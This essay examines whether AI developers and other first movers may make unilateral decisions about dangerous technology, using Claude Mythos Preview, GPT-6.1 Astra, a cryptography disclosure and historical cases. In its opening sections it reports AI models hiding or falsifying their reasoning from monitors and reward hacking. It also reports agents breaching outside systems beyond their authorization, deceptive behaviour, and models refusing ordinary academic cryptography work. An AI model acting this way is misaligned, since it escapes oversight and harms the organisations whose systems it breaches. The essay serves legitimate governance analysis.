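# Whether the first party able to use a powerful technology may decide alone

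## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

Some technologies can harm people who had no part in developing them. The first party able to use or release such a technology, whether a person, company or state, can often make a unilateral decision, which means deciding and acting without the agreement of the others it affects. Whether it may do so is a question of political philosophy and a practical question about how societies govern dangerous technology. In 2026 the question is most urgent in artificial intelligence, where a few companies build systems whose dangers they describe publicly.

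Three terms recur in that debate. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI are the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models. Mills (2026) reported in November, in the Axios news article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that staff had found the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

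Part of the trouble is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error using rewards. It raises capability quickly, but more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, for instance by getting round a safety guardrail. Researchers used to catch much of this by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning from the people monitoring them or show them a misleading version.

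The staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable. One proposal would stop public releases of frontier models and keep them for use inside the companies, perhaps with narrower products for outsiders in fields such as science and mathematics. Other insiders want the companies to stop training new models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Employees with direct knowledge of the matter told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

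Mills does not name these sources or say how many employees hold each view, so the article is good evidence that the dispute exists but rather weak on how the staff divide. Still, the companies themselves would choose among the options under debate.

### Four decisions

People often speak of "releasing" a dangerous technology when they mean several different things. At least four decisions are involved:

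- Building: training a model, or continuing to train it.
- Internal deployment: using the model inside the developer's own organisation, before or instead of releasing it.
- Release: giving outsiders access, whether that means everyone or a chosen few.
- Changing the balance of power: using the technology to gain a lasting advantage over other companies or states, for example by stopping all rivals from building their own.

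The companies make some of these distinctions too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. It prescribes isolated test environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for models that outsiders can access.

These decisions differ greatly in how far they can be reversed. A developer can pause training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI's most advanced training was on pause in August 2026. A developer can also delete a finished model if nobody has stolen a copy. But this does not erase the knowledge that such a model is possible and roughly how to make one, which competitors can use once it spreads.

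Internal deployment is harder to reverse than it looks. The developer can switch the model off, but that does not undo what the model has already done, and the effects may reach outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on institutional control over AI, describes how AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) bypassed network restrictions during internal training and cybersecurity tests at OpenAI between May and July 2026. The agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access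 to the working systems of real organisations. These episodes occurred in tests, so they do not measure the risk of everyday internal use, but they show that a model can endanger outsiders before its developer releases it.

How far a company can reverse a model's release depends largely on how the model is released. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw customers' access. If it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy and the company cannot recall them all. Even withdrawing access does not undo harm already done, since an attacker who used the model to steal a hospital's patient records would still have them.

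A change in the balance of power is the hardest kind to undo, because the party that gains the advantage can use it to stop others from restoring the earlier balance. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a fully automated drone army. Unlike human soldiers, who might refuse an unlawful order, drones might obey it, so a government that commanded them could entrench itself.

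But the line between this decision and an ordinary release is blurry. Amodei also argues that one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, proved that AI models are strategically important tools, both nationally and globally. If that is right, a company that chooses who receives such a model first already has some influence over who is strong and who is vulnerable, even if it doesn't want it.

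Whether a decision can be reversed determines when an objection can still help. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or constrain it beforehand. They add that releasing a model is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. If outsiders first hear of a model when its developer announces it, the developer has already made nearly all of these decisions.

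### The right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others. In public arguments about AI companies, people often confuse it with whether a decision is legal or has good results.

Complying with the law does not settle whether a developer's decision to release a model is legitimate. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is a disclosure law for AI developers. To comply with it, OpenAI publishes its protocols for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If OpenAI does everything the Californian law requires and then releases a model that puts people in India at some risk, the release may be lawful, but those people have no vote in California and no seat on OpenAI's board. The Indian news agency IANS notes in *OpenAI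 shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) that people use ChatGPT across borders while the developers decide which models to release. Such a release is not necessarily illegitimate, since companies lawfully make many decisions that affect foreigners.

A decision can also have a good result without being legitimate. When OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Jackson's reasons were partly specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. The more general reason was that any private company faces strong financial pressure to have the best model on the market. Even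 if a company under that pressure decides well once, it may decide badly the next time, and the public has no remedy if it does.

One reader replied beneath the article that only the model's creator can decide not to release it. This is partly right, since withholding a product does not normally require anyone's permission and exposes nobody to the product's dangers. But OpenAI's power to withhold the model was also the power to release it, which Jackson thinks a private company should not hold alone. The example therefore supports only the narrower claim that OpenAI may have been entitled to withhold its own product, even if it was not entitled to release it.

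### Claude Mythos Preview

Readers can partly trace who decided what from the documents that companies publish. The most detailed is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a long account of the model's abilities and safety tests.

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Further testing showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill is useful both to defenders repairing flaws and to attackers exploiting them.

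In April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the group included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations.

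Anthropic decided to restrict the model, and its account of the decision uses "we" without naming a person. It does assign a related judgement to one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination of how a new model affects the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk. The company makes that assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it wrote for itself. In this case it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and it states in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. The restriction was therefore discretionary, and on its own reading of its rules, Anthropic could apparently have sold the model to everyone.

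Anthropic gathered comments from its own staff and gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for cyber risks, loss of control, weapons-related risks and harmful manipulation. The company says it incorporated their results into its assessment, which gave the testers some influence. But in its account of the decision, Anthropic mentions no outsider who could have blocked either the internal use in February or a general release in April.

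Many of the people the decision excluded seem not to have minded. The software developer Simon Willison had no access to the model but called the restriction a reasonable trade-off, because it gave trusted teams extra time to get ahead of credible dangers. However, his approval came after the decision, and Anthropic had not needed it. The company was less comfortable, and wrote that it was alarmed that the world was heading rapidly towards superhuman systems without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across the industry. In June, Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

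### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that it had cancelled the release. Researchers who had tested the model internally had raised concerns, according to the Reuters story in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. The *Journal* also reported that the model showed more deception than its predecessor.

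Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral", and it does seem to have rested on OpenAI's own tests and standard.

If executives had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra, several people inside OpenAI's corporate structure could have intervened. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a major release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as an instrument of the nonprofit that oversees the business. The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the business's directors, and the restructuring agreements require the business to consider only its mission when it makes decisions about safety and security. These powers are real constraints if the people who hold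 them use them, but those people are part of OpenAI, although state attorneys general have an interest in whether the company keeps to the agreements.

Outsiders had fewer options. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. For example, Jackson recounts that on 28 September, the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had already released Astra.

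The description fits the United States government less well. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of another model, GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. A government's request carries more weight than a researcher's warning, but it falls short of a settled legal power to refuse a release. In early December 2026, the White House's accord with AI companies was still voluntary, and the bills in Congress that would create such a power had not become law.

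OpenAI cancelled only the release. Jain said that the company wants its internal development to be safe too, but that it applies an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. According to Jackson, OpenAI intends to keep using the same base model to create future versions of GPT-6. The decision to build therefore stood, and the cancellation did not by itself end the model's use inside the company. The cancellation removed most of the danger for someone who worries mainly about misuse by customers, but rather little for someone who worries about agents escaping from internal tests.

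### What these decisions leave open

In both cases the company held back, at some commercial cost, and on the available evidence it was probably right to do so. Any objection must therefore be about who has the right to decide, rather than about recklessness. A company might claim that right because it built the model, understands it best or is legally free to sell it, but it is not obvious that any of these entitles it to decide about risks that fall on everybody else.

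The employees who spoke to Mills work on the same systems, but some think the problem is fixable and others would stop training. If a company proceeds because its executives agree with the optimists, it has in effect chosen which experts to listen to.

Another decision is how safe a model must be before it is released. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, but before the end of the month judged the model's successor unfit for release. Both judgements may have been correct. But OpenAI set the standard, measured the models against it and announced the results, so anyone outside the company who wanted to know how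 much risk is too much would have had to take its word.

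## What happened when the first party able to act decided alone?

Other people and organizations faced this kind of choice before AI companies did. Since the 1940s, physicists, molecular biologists, a political magazine, a Chinese biophysicist and two climate start-ups have each been able to do something that could harm people who had no say in it. It helps to compare who could act in each case, what they knew at the time, whom they asked, and what followed.

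### The atomic bomb

The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had to decide whether to test the bomb and, separately, whether to use it on Japan. They consulted different people about each decision.

Some feared that the test might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread around the planet and kill everyone. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, calling this "the ultimate catastrophe" and saying he would prefer slavery under the Nazis to taking the chance. The novelist Pearl Buck published the remark in 1959 after interviewing Compton, so it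 is a memory rather than a record from 1942. Buck also wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who did some of the early calculations, later denied that there had ever been such a probability.

The physicists' reassurance rested on comparing the energy that fusing nuclei add to very hot air with the energy that electrons radiate away. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this comparison in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately assumed values that exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times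 the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and in a fireball large enough to pose a danger, the electrons would lose further energy to light, which would stop the reaction. Even so, the three men called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They finished the report in August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) therefore gets the order wrong when it presents the report as a warning that the project overrode. However, the wartime calculations were probably similar and no more certain. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with later, much bigger bombs, because the physicists had been extrapolating further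 from known facts. So Häggström is still right that the people in charge thought the danger was very small but did not know it was zero.

Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released it. The attitudes are comparable, but the evidence is less so. Whether air can burn in this way is a matter of physics, and in 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. What a language model can do depends partly on what people later build around it, so no calculation before release could settle the question.

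The physicists discussed the danger among themselves, but Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner who later wrote about the episode, found no evidence that they ever raised it with civilian authorities. Some of them joked about it until the last few minutes. When the flash lasted longer than expected, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, thought for a moment that the disaster had happened.

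An outsider did object the following year. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, feared, wrongly, that an underwater bomb test might start fusion in the sea. Bridgman admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. Bridgman worried even more that people might turn against science in general if they later learned that the scientists had seemed careless and had relied on flimsy evidence of safety.

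The United States did need Britain's agreement to use the bomb on Japan. In the *Quebec Agreement* of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the weapon against third parties without the other's consent. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945. The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which oversaw the collaboration, record Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson telling the meeting that the British government concurred. Britain therefore had a formal veto, and the Americans respected it even in wartime and in complete secrecy. But Britain was an ally that had helped develop the bomb and wanted to win the same war. The veto also covered only use against third parties, so the British were not consenting to any risk from the test.

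In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before observers from many countries, and predicted that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control much harder to negotiate. That same month, four senior scientists on the project told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

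The arms race followed, although it might well have happened anyway, since Soviet spies were already inside the project. According to the National Security Archive, historians still dispute whether the bombings were necessary to avert an invasion of Japan, and whether President Truman was partly trying to intimidate the Soviet Union. Franck's committee could dissent in writing but could not delay the decision.

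### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Dozens of laboratories could do this or soon would be able to, but they knew very little about the danger. Nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to create a bacterium of roughly this kind, but put the experiment off after colleagues objected.

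In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. They could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows laboratories complied.

The following February about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated danger rose. For example, riskier experiments would require special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also asked scientists to keep avoiding the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into rules for the scientists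 it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA research is the best-known case of scientists holding back from something they could do, but critics have objected from the start to how they went about it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier but excluded much of what worried the public.

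Members of the public got a formal say a year later in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months and appointed a board of residents to examine them. The board listened to scientists on both sides, then let the research go ahead with extra safeguards. This makes it harder to argue that the question was too technical for anyone but specialists, although the board could start from the Asilomar precautions.

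People who want AI companies to pause often cite Asilomar, but pausing was easier for the biologists. In 1974 few of them had a product to sell, public agencies paid for most of their work, and the pause delayed their research by months without losing them a market.

### The hydrogen bomb and *The Progressive*

In the 1970s a handful of governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish the mechanism. Its reporter Howard Morland had worked it out from unclassified material and interviews, so in principle other determined amateurs could have done the same.

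The staff knew that publication might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build hydrogen bombs, but they thought the benefit would outweigh that risk. They believed that secrecy fuelled the Cold War by letting a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, *The Unilateralist's Curse*). They were therefore questioning the legitimacy of a few officials deciding for everybody, yet their remedy was to let a few journalists do the same.

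The magazine gave the government a chance to object by sending material to the Department of Energy to check for accuracy, and the government went to court. In March 1979 a federal judge barred publication. The ban lasted about six months, until a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by a computer programmer that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. A judge's order is about as strong a check as a democracy has, but this one could not restrain everyone else who might work out the secret.

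Bostrom and colleagues use the episode as an example of the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an action to be taken too often when each of several well-meaning parties can take it alone. They add that it is perhaps too soon to say whether publication was wrong, and we may never be able to tell. India announced in 1998 that it had tested a thermonuclear device. No public evidence connects the test to the article, but a weapons programme that had used the article would be unlikely to admit it.

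### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV normally needs to enter cells. Many laboratories could have attempted this with the help of a fertility clinic, but they had refrained, partly because of local laws and partly because of a shared norm. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had declared it irresponsible to create such a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it.

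He Jiankui knew about the norm. He also knew, or should have known, that the edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so their effects were uncertain. The medical need was also weak, because doctors already had safer ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting a child.

He Jiankui consulted selectively. The parents signed consent forms that described the project as AIDS vaccine development. Several American scientists knew something of the plan, and some urged him to stop, but none raised a public alarm. Chinese investigators later found that he had forged the ethical review. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. By then another woman had given birth to a third edited child. China then made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

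Nearly every scientist in the field had respected the norm, but it failed because one broke it. Prison may have deterred imitators, but it came too late to protect the three children. The case is less informative about technologies that endanger everyone, since the risk fell on the children and perhaps their descendants.

### Private solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, usually with fine particles in the stratosphere. It is a standard example in the ethics of consent because it would affect every country. Two start-ups have approached it in very different ways.

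In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government, and the company now sells "cooling credits" to pay for more launches. The quantities are far too small to change the climate measurably. Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit such experiments, and in 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about the company's flights. The company may not last long, because *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

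Stardust has much more money and has been more cautious. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants governments as its customers. If it keeps to that plan, governments will decide whether to deploy the particles. But a company that profits when a government deploys has a strong reason to persuade one to do so, and that government could agree without the consent of the other countries affected.

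Governments have no common position. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted a non-binding restriction on geoengineering in 2010, but the United States does not belong to the convention. Several American states, including Tennessee and Florida, have passed bans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* opposes state and federal bans on research and argues that scientists should investigate the technology responsibly and publish whatever they find. In November, *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, warned that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. The same month, Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders to discuss deliberate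 climate intervention. Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar could apply to this meeting too.

A lone actor is nevertheless unlikely to take control of the global temperature, according to research described in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). One reason is that the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. Anyone who wanted lasting cooling would have to keep flying for decades to replace them, and governments that objected would see the flights, whereas a company that publishes the weights of an AI model needs to act only once.

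### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

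*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a more worrying account of what the companies knew. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Google had also made progress, though less. This is compatible with the joint statement, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but someone who read only the statement would probably not have guessed it.

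The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had been in private talks since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes for the United States. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the centre had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, but referred reporters to the NSA on the question of who had made it.

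The public learned of this in a confusing order. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published an unrelated and impractical attack on the post-quantum standards. On Wednesday the NSA urged faster upgrades because of discoveries it did not describe, while US agencies jointly denied any "immediate and widespread threat" the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. The missing details allowed rumours to spread that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). The joint statement on Saturday was partly an attempt to calm people.

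There are good arguments for how the companies behaved. They went to an outside authority before going public, and keeping the methods secret gives defenders time to upgrade. Consulting many more people would have risked spreading the secret. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the usual advice to consult widely does not work when the disputed step is sharing information.

However, the authority they went to has its own interests. Because the NSA breaks foreign codes, early knowledge of a weakness could help it read other countries' communications. There is no evidence that it has used these findings this way. But people everywhere rely on the same cryptography, and other governments depended on Washington to decide when they would learn of the findings.

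Sources disagree about whether the government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies oppose slowing down, arguing that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway, but they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

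Those safeguards affect people whom nobody seems to have consulted. The academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs considers the safety concerns legitimate but fears a catastrophe for public research. In his *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), colleagues describe frontier models refusing ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs thinks this could give the NSA the control over independent cryptography that it has sought at various times for half a century. If he is right, a precaution taken by two companies and one agency may weaken the outside researchers who would otherwise check all three.

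VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime". The article names no sources for the claim. If it is accurate, AI companies are less free to act alone than their published accounts suggest. But because the veto is secret, the public cannot know what standard the officials apply or whether they apply it fairly.

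### How much the cases prove

These cases cannot show how often unilateral decisions go wrong, because there are only a few of them and people remember them for being dramatic. History books would rarely mention a researcher who quietly dropped a dangerous project, or one who went ahead without asking and harmed nobody.

The impression that famous cases leave depends on which ones are selected. Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting and expected them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Cases like Austin's make acting alone look reckless, while cases like Edward Jenner's 1796 trial of smallpox vaccination on a gardener's eight-year-old son make it look brilliant.

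Outcomes, good or bad, are also a poor guide to the quality of decisions. The 1945 nuclear test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the physicists were lucky to the extent that they were unsure of this. Nobody would survive to record a failure of that size, so any history of such gambles will include only successes. Even if all three of the edited children live long and healthy lives, He Jiankui was wrong to proceed given what he knew in 2018.

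A single case can refute a general claim. The 1974 case shows that competing scientists sometimes hold back, and He Jiankui's shows that voluntary restraint can fail. The cases also suggest, more weakly, that people who consult before acting tend to choose someone with a stake in the project. The Americans asked their wartime ally, the biologists asked mostly other biologists, He asked couples who wanted a child, and the AI companies went to their own government. In Cambridge, by contrast, residents who would bear the risk and had no part in the work made the decision, and they let the research continue.

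## Does being first give a developer the authority to decide?

The residents who reviewed DNA research in Cambridge had an obvious claim to a say because they would live near the laboratories. A company that is first to build a powerful AI model needs a different basis for its claim. Its defenders usually argue that people should be free to innovate without asking permission, that the company owns what it built, that it understands the system best, or that regulators know too little to do better.

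### The case for the developer

The best-known version of the argument from freedom is policy analyst Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer argues that, by default, people should be free to try new technologies while society deals with problems as they appear. This default has much in its favor, since nobody can predict everything a new tool will be good for, and established firms would use a permission system to block competitors. But Thierer makes an exception where someone can show a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. Critics would have to make that case against most software, but the developers of frontier models make much of it themselves, as OpenAI did when it classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. It is also doubtful that society can deal with problems later once a company has published a model's weights. The argument therefore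 justifies developing most AI products without permission, but probably not the few that could endanger everyone.

Owning a model gives a developer less authority to release it than it may seem to. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. A developer has laboured on its model, although it also used text that millions of other people wrote. Even if it owns the model outright, ownership is largely a right to keep other people away from something. An American patent, for example, lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but gives the holder no right to use it. A company that patents a drug still needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended very strong property rights, wrote in *Anarchy, State,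 and Utopia* (1974) that owning a knife does not entitle him to leave it in your chest. A release that only risks harm is a less clear case than a stabbing, but owning the model does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

The argument from knowledge is better, because knowledge affects how good the decision will be. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) calls the view that the company with the most capable models should have a privileged role in governing them "frontier-provider sovereignty". Such a company usually learns of a danger first and knows most about how it tested the model. Wang accepts that this justifies strong control over the release of dangerous capabilities, but not over what other organisations then do with a model. The developer may not know the local law or who would be hurt, and others suffer the consequences of its mistakes, which Wang calls "authority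 without consequence".

Wang would give the final say over particular actions to the organisation that deploys the model and is accountable for the results. Wang has designed a control system around this idea and so has an interest in the conclusion. The proposal also does little for the victims of a cyberattack, who neither built nor deployed the model. Wang treats Amodei's June 2026 essay as the clearest statement of the developer's side. This is odd, because the essay proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous models.

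A more basic objection is that knowing best does not give someone the authority to decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the mistake of assuming that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon who knows exactly which operation you need still may not perform it without your permission. The developer's expertise also covers only part of the decision. The developer may know better than anyone how much a model would help an attacker, but it has no special insight into how much of that risk people elsewhere would accept in exchange for better software.

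Regulators have a mixed record. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a stricter drug law passed by Congress in 1962 had cut the number of new drugs in the United States by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. But just before that law passed, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide for lack of safety evidence, while the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey could insist on evidence because the company needed approval to sell the drug.

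Regulators may often lack information because they lack the power to demand it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices with the UK's AI Security Institute. The FDA receives evidence before a device goes on sale and can order changes or a recall, whereas the institute sees unreleased models only when developers agree and cannot block a release. Even with more access, regulators could not rule out dangerous abilities, because tests can reveal that a model has one but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models notice when they are being tested. Developers face the same difficulty when they test their own models.

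None of these arguments depends on being first. A rival that finished a similar model a month later would own its model, understand it and be just as free to innovate. Being first lets a company decide before anyone can stop it, which gives it no authority to do so and is a reason to worry about any authority it has.

### Theories of legitimate authority

Philosophers disagree about what gives anyone the right to decide for others, so a developer might have that right under some accounts but not others. Its best chance is probably Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), on which expertise can confer authority. Raz argues that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on reasons they already have by following the first person's instructions than by working things out alone. For example, a hiker who wants to cross a glacier alive does better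 to obey a guide who knows where the crevasses are.

A developer could have this kind of authority over a customer. If it warns a hospital not to let a model adjust drug doses unsupervised, the hospital has good reason to obey. But releasing a model changes what may happen to people regardless of how they act, and gives them no instructions they could follow to serve their own aims better. Rost adds that on Raz's account people need not understand an authority's reasoning if they can judge its record. Rost is discussing a superintelligence that governs people, but the point has some force here too. A developer has a record with earlier models, though it may be a poor guide to a model that can do things no earlier one could.

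Locke's political theory is less favourable to the developer than his theory of property is. He held that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. But he thought consent could be tacit, so that merely travelling on a country's roads counts as agreeing to obey its government. A company might similarly claim that people who use AI products have accepted its decisions.

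A. John Simmons explains when silence counts as consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, the chairman of a board reschedules a meeting and asks for objections. He can reasonably treat silence as agreement because the members know he is asking them something, and they have the time and means to object without suffering badly for it. Nobody asks the public anything comparable before a model's release, so the public's silence doesn't count as agreement. Customers accept terms of service, but only for themselves, and whether a particular risk requires a person's consent is a separate question.

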